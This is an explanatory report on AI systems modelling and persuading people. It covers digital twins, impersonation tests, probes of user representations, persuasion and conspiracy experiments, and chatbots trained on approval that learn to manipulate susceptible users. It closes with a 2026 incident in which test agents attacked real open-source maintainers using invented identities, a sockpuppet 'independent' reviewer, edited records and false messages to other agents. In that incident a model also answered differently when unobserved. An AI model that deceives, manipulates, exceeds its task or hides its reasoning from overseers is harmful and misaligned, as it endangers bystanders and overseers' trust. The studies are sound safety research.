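Twins also make fewer mistakes than people. Zhang and Ma looked at 16 well-known effects that Toubia's volunteers had shown, many of them errors of judgement. The best model reproduced 11 of them and the worst reproduced five. One task tests anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. When asked how many countries Africa has, three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90% of the time, whatever number came first. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries some risk, but with five of the models, fewer than 10% of the twins refused it.

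This could be a serious handicap for an AI that has to rely on its overseers' mistakes. A model that predicts sensible behavior would miss opportunities and fail to anticipate stubbornness or panic. Twins may also be slow to adjust to changed circumstances. In data that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and what was happening at the time hardly affected their accuracy.

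Relevant information does help. When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to personality questions, twins given a person's answers to closely related questions did nearly as well as twins given everything, and both did better than twins given only facts such as age and sex. An AI that reads someone's email for a year might therefore learn more of what it needs than it would from a questionnaire on general topics, but these experiments did not test that.

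Some of the failures also come from how the models apply what they know. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, studied the film ratings of 500 people. They gave GPT-4.1 mini each person's ratings of up to 250 films and had it predict that person's ratings of 250 others. The average correlation with the real ratings was 0.35. They then tried an indirect method:

1. Have the twins rate every film, including a target film that no real person has rated yet.
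2. Use the twins' ratings to learn a statistical rule that predicts the rating of the target film from the ratings of the other films. The rule might be, for example, that twins who like two particular war films also tend to like the target.
3. Apply that rule to the ratings that the real person gave to the other films.

This raised the correlation to 0.52, while putting the same extra ratings into the model's instructions raised it only to 0.41. The language model had evidently captured a good deal about which tastes go together, but it was poor at applying this to a particular person, and ordinary statistics did that better. Agents can write and run statistical programs, so an AI predicting people would not have to rely on its own initial guesses. However, the method needs plenty of real answers from the person, and a film rating is easier to predict than a decision to betray an employer.

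Even a weak predictor can be useful to someone who has many people to choose from. Suppose that one person in ten would accept a bribe, and that the twins' scores for willingness correlate at 0.2 with people's real willingness. If both follow bell curves, about 22% of the people with the top 1% of scores would accept. An AI that approached only those people would roughly double its success rate compared with choosing at random. But nearly four in five would still turn it down, and any of them could report it.

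### Impersonating someone to their friends

An AI with a good enough model of a person could also impersonate them, for example to make an order seem to come from the head of a company. Fooling people who know that person is harder than just passing for human, which is no longer difficult. In one version of Turing's test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator exchanges messages with two players. One is the target, a person the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator. All three discuss an absurd problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and after at most ten minutes the interrogator has to say which player is the target.

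In the main experiment, a language model impersonated one of the researchers, and 20 friends and colleagues were the interrogators. The model could search ten years of that researcher's private messages. The researchers had first watched 30 people play the game among themselves to see which signs identify a person, and they designed the system to copy those signs, including word choice, personality and facts about the person's life.

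Interrogators correctly picked the researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten more rounds, the machine and a human friend both impersonated the researcher. The interrogators picked the machine as the researcher seven times and the friend three times.

Wellyanto and colleagues stress that neither result differs significantly from chance. With only 20 rounds, the interrogators would have needed 15 correct answers to show that they could tell the difference. The results are consistent with a true success rate for interrogators of about 43% to 82%, so the machine may have imitated the person almost perfectly or fairly poorly.

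The rules also helped the impersonator. Interrogators could not ask what they had given the target for a birthday, the kind of question a suspicious friend would ask first. A system with the message archive might be able to answer, but it might not if the two had only talked about the gift in person. In an earlier experiment with a similar archive, the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from the person. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the machine's replies failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Impersonation may therefore work best on a bank clerk or junior employee who knows the person's name and position but doesn't know them personally.

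### Looking for the user inside the model

These experiments all measure a model's output, so they can't show whether it has anything like an internal picture of the user. In an open-weight model, researchers can look for one directly in the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each word of a conversation and updates from layer to layer. If the model represents the user's age, for instance, some pattern in the activations should differ between older and younger users.

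The simplest tool for finding such a pattern is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from conversations where they already know the answer. A common kind calculates

P(trait | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The expression w·h means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Suppose, to keep it short, that there are only two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), and that the probe for "the user is over 65" has learned w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then

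w·h + b = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2,

and the probability comes out at about 0.88.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes in this way on a chatbot version of Meta's Llama 2. They read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from its activations. They displayed the estimates beside the chat, where users could see them change during the conversation.

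Because a model doesn't always use the information it contains, Chen and colleagues also changed the activations. In the toy example, subtracting w from h gives (−0.5, 1.5), which lowers the estimated probability that the user is over 65 from 0.88 to about 0.05. If the chatbot then answers as it would for someone younger, the pattern was affecting its behaviour. The real chatbot's advice shifted when they changed its estimates, which is good evidence that it had a simple human model and acted on it.

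That model consisted of a few broad categories, and much of the probes' training data came from conversations in which language models played the users. A language model playing an old man may mention his grandchildren more often than a real one would. Probes trained on such conversations might detect stereotyped topics better than they detect age.

To learn more than categories, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce (2025) trained a second language model to read the first model's activations and answer questions about the user in ordinary words. This removes the need to build a new probe for every trait, but the second model can guess plausibly from the topic of the conversation, so researchers have to check that its answers reflect what the first model represents.

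In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined how Llama 3 70B tracks characters' beliefs in very simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. To find out which activations matter, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a story, copied selected activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the model gives each character, object and drink a kind of label for its place in the story and stores the matching labels together. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to look back and retrieve "beer". If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model adds another label, which lets it retrieve what Bob did when asked about Carla's beliefs.

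This mechanism attributes beliefs and does more than count words that often occur together, but it does so by keeping track of who saw what in short stories that state this explicitly. Nobody has yet traced a comparable mechanism in a model that is working out, over weeks of messages, whether a real colleague has become suspicious.

Developers have their own reason to look for a model's representation of its overseers' beliefs, because reading it might give them some warning of Bostrom's treacherous turn. They could detect that the model was tracking what its overseers had failed to notice, even while everything it wrote to them looked harmless.

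## Experiments on changing what people believe and do

Language models are still poor at predicting how one person will differ from another, but that would matter less if an AI could persuade people without such predictions. To test this, researchers measure persuasion effects, which are the differences in belief or behaviour between people who have talked with a persuader and a control group who have not.

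### Machines against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The AI systems and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each target rated their agreement with a proposal about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not say whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were told to persuade by providing information.

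Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. Others had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All except the members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

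| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasion effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
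| AI | – | – | About 13 |
| AI held to human speed and length | – | – | About 10 |

The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people tested. Of the targets who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI average.

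The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. At any moment in an old transcript, they could ask what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasion effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

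### Speed, length and the number of facts

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI systems replied in under a second and averaged 294 words. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to roughly the debaters' length. With these limits, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

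The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effects. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no further advantage for AI persuaders over human ones.

This is good evidence, though not quite proof, that the AI systems won by supplying more information faster. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once, and long, fast messages may also have left people less time to think of objections. If that were the main reason the AI systems won, their effects would probably have faded faster than the humans' did, but a later survey found no sign of this.

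Nobody knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Or different people might respond to different facts, so a persuader who offers more of them is more likely to include the right one. Suppose each fact has a 5% chance of changing a particular person's mind. Twelve facts then have a 46% chance of changing it (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 facts have an 85% chance. Someone who knew the person well enough to pick the right fact would need only one. If this explanation is correct, a persuader can make up for not understanding the individual by offering many facts, just as a recruiter can by approaching many possible recruits.

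Presenting many facts persuades people only when the extra facts do no harm. They rarely do harm in an argument about transport policy. But in the persuasion games described earlier, some facts made the target prefer a rival proposal, and o3 did badly against the bot partly because it disclosed too much. Someone trying to recruit an accomplice has the same problem, since an extra fact could reveal the plan.

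### What it adds to know the person

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm a common fear about AI persuasion, that a machine could persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person's weaknesses. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some of the opponents, both human and machine, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

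Salvi and colleagues compared the results with debates between two people who had no such data. When GPT-4 had the data, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher, or 1.81 times as high. That corresponds to

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%,

so GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in about 64% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over people was 22%, which could easily be chance. People given the data did no better than people without it.

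The article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated benefit is still large, at 49%, but its margin of error runs from −3% to +128%, so the data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

A much larger experiment suggests that personalisation makes models slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations between 19 models and 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. AISI researchers led the study, which *Science* published in December 2025. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation: they put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models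 on conversations labelled with personal details, and used such details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasion effect, and no method added more than one point. The table compares this with the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Points added to the persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
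| Having open models send the reply that another model predicts will persuade best | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The two results are compatible, since a small benefit falls within Salvi and colleagues' margin of error. They also instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by writing more. Without personal data, it did about as well as people, as did the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down. Other experiments have had different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one from 2024 in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

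A model of people in general increased persuasion more than information about the individual did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasion effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The predictor is a human model in this report's sense, but it learned how people tend to respond and could work without knowing who they were.

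Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. This may partly be because it could answer their objections, although a conversation also has room for more facts. Even a chatbot with no personal data can learn from what someone writes during the conversation, so the experiment measures the value of a few extra details about a person, mostly of the kind found in a survey. It doesn't show what an AI could do with ten years of someone's messages, or with the kind of dossier that agents can now compile. National policy may also be an unusually easy subject to discuss without knowing the listener. Getting a particular official to approve a suspicious request could depend far more on what that official fears.

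### Finding the susceptible few

A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation added 20 points to the effect on one person in 50 and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the large experiment found. That experiment doesn't show that such a group exists, but if one does, it would matter much more than the average to an AI looking for accomplices.

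*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a chatbot could learn to find such people without anyone intending it. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models on simulated users' approval, the equivalent of a thumbs up. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users approved of sensible advice, but susceptible ones approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

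The arithmetic of approval explains why. Suppose that ordinary users approve of good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time, and that susceptible users do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice earns approval in

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 88.6%

of conversations. Bad advice for everyone would earn about 21%, but a chatbot that matches its advice to the user earns 90%. The gain over consistent good advice is only 1.4 points, yet training can still find it.

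Manipulation is harder for the developer to find when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Someone who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the chatbot trained with this mix of users. Countermeasures sometimes made the manipulation worse. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that a ticket booking had gone through when it had failed. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

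The users in these experiments were language models, and their descriptions often hinted that they were gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues report that the results did not depend on those hints, but real people may be harder to judge. The models were also far weaker than current ones. The experiments are best taken as evidence that training on approval gives a model an incentive to tell people apart, even if doing so barely changes its average score.

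### Persuading people of falsehoods

If lies were much less convincing than truths, human overseers would have some natural protection against a deceptive AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated check against web sources rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

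A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and nearly as effectively. One participant's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence.

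People did not seem to notice the falsehoods. They rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more. In the contest with expert persuaders, listeners' suspicions of lying were also almost unrelated to the share of a persuader's claims that were false.

But lying may not be what makes models persuasive. In the experiment published in *Science*, the conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep supplying claims may run out of reliable ones.

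Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. Sometimes the model began collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it argued for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. An overseer would find this hard to catch, because each statement would pass a fact-check.

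Costello and colleagues then allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. This protects people from users who want to spread falsehoods, but a misaligned model could have its own reasons to deceive and would not need instructions.

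The most encouraging result is that the false beliefs could be corrected. After the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, a second conversation told participants that the model had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the ordinary model, the participant who had become 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%. So an AI that relied on false beliefs would have to keep its targets away from anyone who could correct them, at least until they had done what it wanted. Participants were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. Arguments against a theory greatly changed what they said they would post on social media, but arguments for it had much less effect. This reluctance would make it harder for an AI to get its converts to recruit others.

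### From opinions to actions

An AI that wants someone to rent it a server must get that person to act as well as agree. In their fourth experiment on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured one kind of action, donating money. Each target had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, while those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they could not use their voices or faces.

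Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier work had suggested that general information about an issue does less to make people act. That work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), was also an AISI project and had 14,779 participants. Models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

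The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act added 21.2, and letting the model combine all the techniques added 23.7. Strategies that changed opinions more did not get more signatures. This is only weak evidence that opinion and action are unrelated, because the strategies differed too little in signatures to show a relationship clearly. But it does limit the explanation from the contest with debaters. Machines may win arguments by supplying more facts faster, but that may not be how they get people to act.

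The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but got extra signatures mainly from people who did. This suggests that an AI seeking help may have an easier time finding sympathisers and prompting them to act than converting opponents. Identifying the sympathisers would require at least a crude model of people.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are small commitments, and all the participants were paid to talk. The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, about 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month. After the contest with debaters, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The researchers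 also could not detect any effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

The fading of persuasion's effects matters less for some routes to takeover than for others. If an AI persuades a guard to open a door, the guard can't undo that by changing his mind later. But an AI that ruled by persuasion would have to keep persuading its subjects to obey.

### A month with a chatbot

A chatbot that people talk to every day could renew its influence before it faded. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied its warmth by adjusting its activations, much as other researchers changed a chatbot's estimate of its user's age:

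h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's activations, v is a pattern associated with seeking a relationship, and λ sets how strongly the pattern is applied. At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, professed feelings and talked about itself as a friend might, and at λ = −1, it was cold and formal.

People found the warmer chatbots more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. As the month went on, participants reported more sadness when conversations ended, with most of the increase in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The sadness was greater with the warmer chatbots. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warmer chatbots did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

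Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, because the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level, at about 0.28.

Understanding the user contributed surprisingly little to attachment. Half of the chatbots could draw on their earlier conversations with the person. Participants noticed this, but they became about as attached to the chatbots without memory. Warm chatbots with no memory still seemed to have adapted more to their user than cold ones did, apparently because warmth made participants feel known.

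Warmth also slightly increased people's reliance on the chatbot, a measure that included acting on its advice. A four-week experiment could not ethically test whether someone would take a serious risk for a chatbot they had grown fond of.

### Experts who went along with an agent

Someone who works with an agent may never have a conversation that feels like persuasion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions. In the underlying study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to recommend whether to expand or discontinue an advisory programme.

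The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

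Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, so chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. A better measure of the agent's influence is the 72-point difference between an option's share of the choices when the agent favoured it (86%) and when the agent favoured the alternative (14%). *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken the other side switched 60% of the time.

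The agent also favoured one of the final recommendations, chosen at random. Its direct influence on the recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But 82% of the recommendations could be predicted from the coin flips alone, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly through technical choices made along the way.

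In their written justifications, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This suggests that many did not realise how much the agent had influenced them. The evidence is not conclusive, because people asked to justify a decision often give the reasons without saying where they heard them. Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

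Going along with the software was reasonable, because both options were defensible, the farms were imaginary, and an analyst had little to gain from arguing. The sample was also small, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, a difference of 72 points is too large for any of this to explain.

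The result is relevant to the deception of overseers because an agent that wanted a particular outcome might not have to lie or work out what its supervisor believed. It could do most of the work and argue each time for whichever defensible option suited it, and no single choice would look suspicious. The agent in this experiment had a preference for each choice but no plan connecting them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could steer a long project this way.

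### How developers treat manipulation

AI developers disagree about whether to treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which dangerous abilities to test for, made persuasion one of its four main categories in December 2023. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. The revised framework covers only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

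By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result.

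The experiments don't settle which company is right. A 13-point shift on a policy question is far from severe harm, and most of it disappears within months. But OpenAI's definition makes it easy to overlook an ability that causes harm indirectly. For example, persuading an engineer to disable a monitoring system would not itself kill anyone, but it might remove the protection against a model capable of killing people.

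A threshold based on ability would also miss part of the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that earlier experiments did not record how often models use manipulative techniques. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained were far too weak to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, yet they manipulated the few users who were susceptible to it. To detect this behavior, developers would have to test models with the people most likely to be susceptible and look at what the models do when nobody has asked them to persuade.

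## Incidents in which AI agents deceived or pressured people

In July 2026, an AI model deceived real people, although no one had asked it to persuade anyone. UK AISI was testing whether agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as "capture the flag". It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

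Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in 44 runs.

### The fake reviewer

The worst run lasted about a day and a half. AISI's full technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes what the agent did to people.

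1. The agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words connected with the test. It found an open-source project, meaning one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It apparently concluded, wrongly, that the project was part of the test.
2. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then proposed a change that it described as a fix for a crash, but that contained malicious code.
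3. It emailed both maintainers under invented identities to get the change accepted.
4. A bystander warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in it downloaded or ran anything.
5. Using a second account, the agent posed as an unconnected user who had reviewed the code and found no malware. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

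Before the maintainer refused the code, the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Record reports that it had also said the malicious content was there by accident, an excuse that is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no such content.

The agent also tried to influence other agents. It left public messages offering to work with them on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One message, written to look as if it came from an automated service, falsely told the next agent that the change had been approved.

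AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. The conditions explain how the agents could reach strangers, but not why one of them chose to deceive them. AISI suggests that the difficulty of the task played a part, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

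### What the agent understood about people

Timing the second account's comment required some insight into how people judge witnesses. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes after its own denial so that the comment would look independent. Readers who see two supportive comments arrive together may suspect that one person wrote both. The agent predicted this and timed the comment to prevent it, much like the animation software described earlier.

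This incident comes closer to strategic deception, as Shi and colleagues define it, than Hagendorff's burglar stories did, because nobody gave AISI's agent a reason to deceive. Its only goal was to find the hidden text, and it worked out for itself that misleading a maintainer might help. According to its summarised reasoning, it delayed in order to deceive. Such reasoning does not always reliably show what caused a model's behaviour, but here it closely matches the agent's actions.

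It is harder to say how much of this the agent worked out about these particular people. Models learn from text that describes many fake endorsements, so the agent may have reused a familiar trick. It also did so clumsily. The bystander had already explained what was wrong with the code, anyone could check that explanation, and an endorsement from a new account with no reputation was poor evidence against it. A skilled swindler might have apologised, withdrawn the change and tried a different project.

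### Why it treated a real person as part of the test

The agent's most basic mistake was to treat the real people it was targeting as inventions of the test's designers, calling them "personas". In August, AISI could not say how far the model had recognised that they were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives AISI's fuller analysis. The researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and studied the reasons it gave for answering no. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and in 83% it cited the maintainer's profile, which mentioned using AI tools, though plenty of real programmers have such files and profiles.

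Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with these arguments. It can be written in terms of odds:

P(staged | clue) / P(real | clue) = [P(clue | staged) / P(clue | real)] × [P(staged) / P(real)]

A clue should change the agent's estimate of whether a project is staged only if the clue is more likely in one case than in the other. In about a fifth of the answers, the agent argued that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. But the agent had found the project by searching for that theme, so any project it found would have matched. The first ratio on the right is therefore about 1, and the match is not evidence either way. Even several weak clues change the odds little. Suppose the odds that a project found this way is staged are 1 to 100, and the agent finds five independent clues, each 1.2 times as likely if the project is staged. The odds rise only to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, to 100.

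Another argument was that a legitimate exercise would never require deceiving a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The premise is sensible, but the right conclusion is that the exercise did not require deceiving the maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 made, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were merely careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. It also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. Its claims that the maintainer was simulated became more frequent as its attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence pointed against any link with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue its task.

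A separate analysis of four similar incidents supports that explanation. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence fairly well when its answer did not affect a task.

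In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

### Saying that people would be hurt, and attacking anyway

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, the software that runs an agent periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and made up to 16 edits, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or removing details the model had misread. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated internet, and separately asked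 it what it thought of the attack.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack these people, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

This looks like Bensinger's genie, which knows but doesn't care, though it could also be another knowing-doing gap. The effect of the explicit order counts somewhat against a knowing-doing gap, because it shows that information in the summary could change what the model did. But a fact is harder to apply than an order, because the model has to work out what the fact implies. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

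Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode.

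Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might cause harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also found its answers inconsistent in general, but this difference suggests that they depended partly on who it expected to read them, which is relevant to the deception of overseers.

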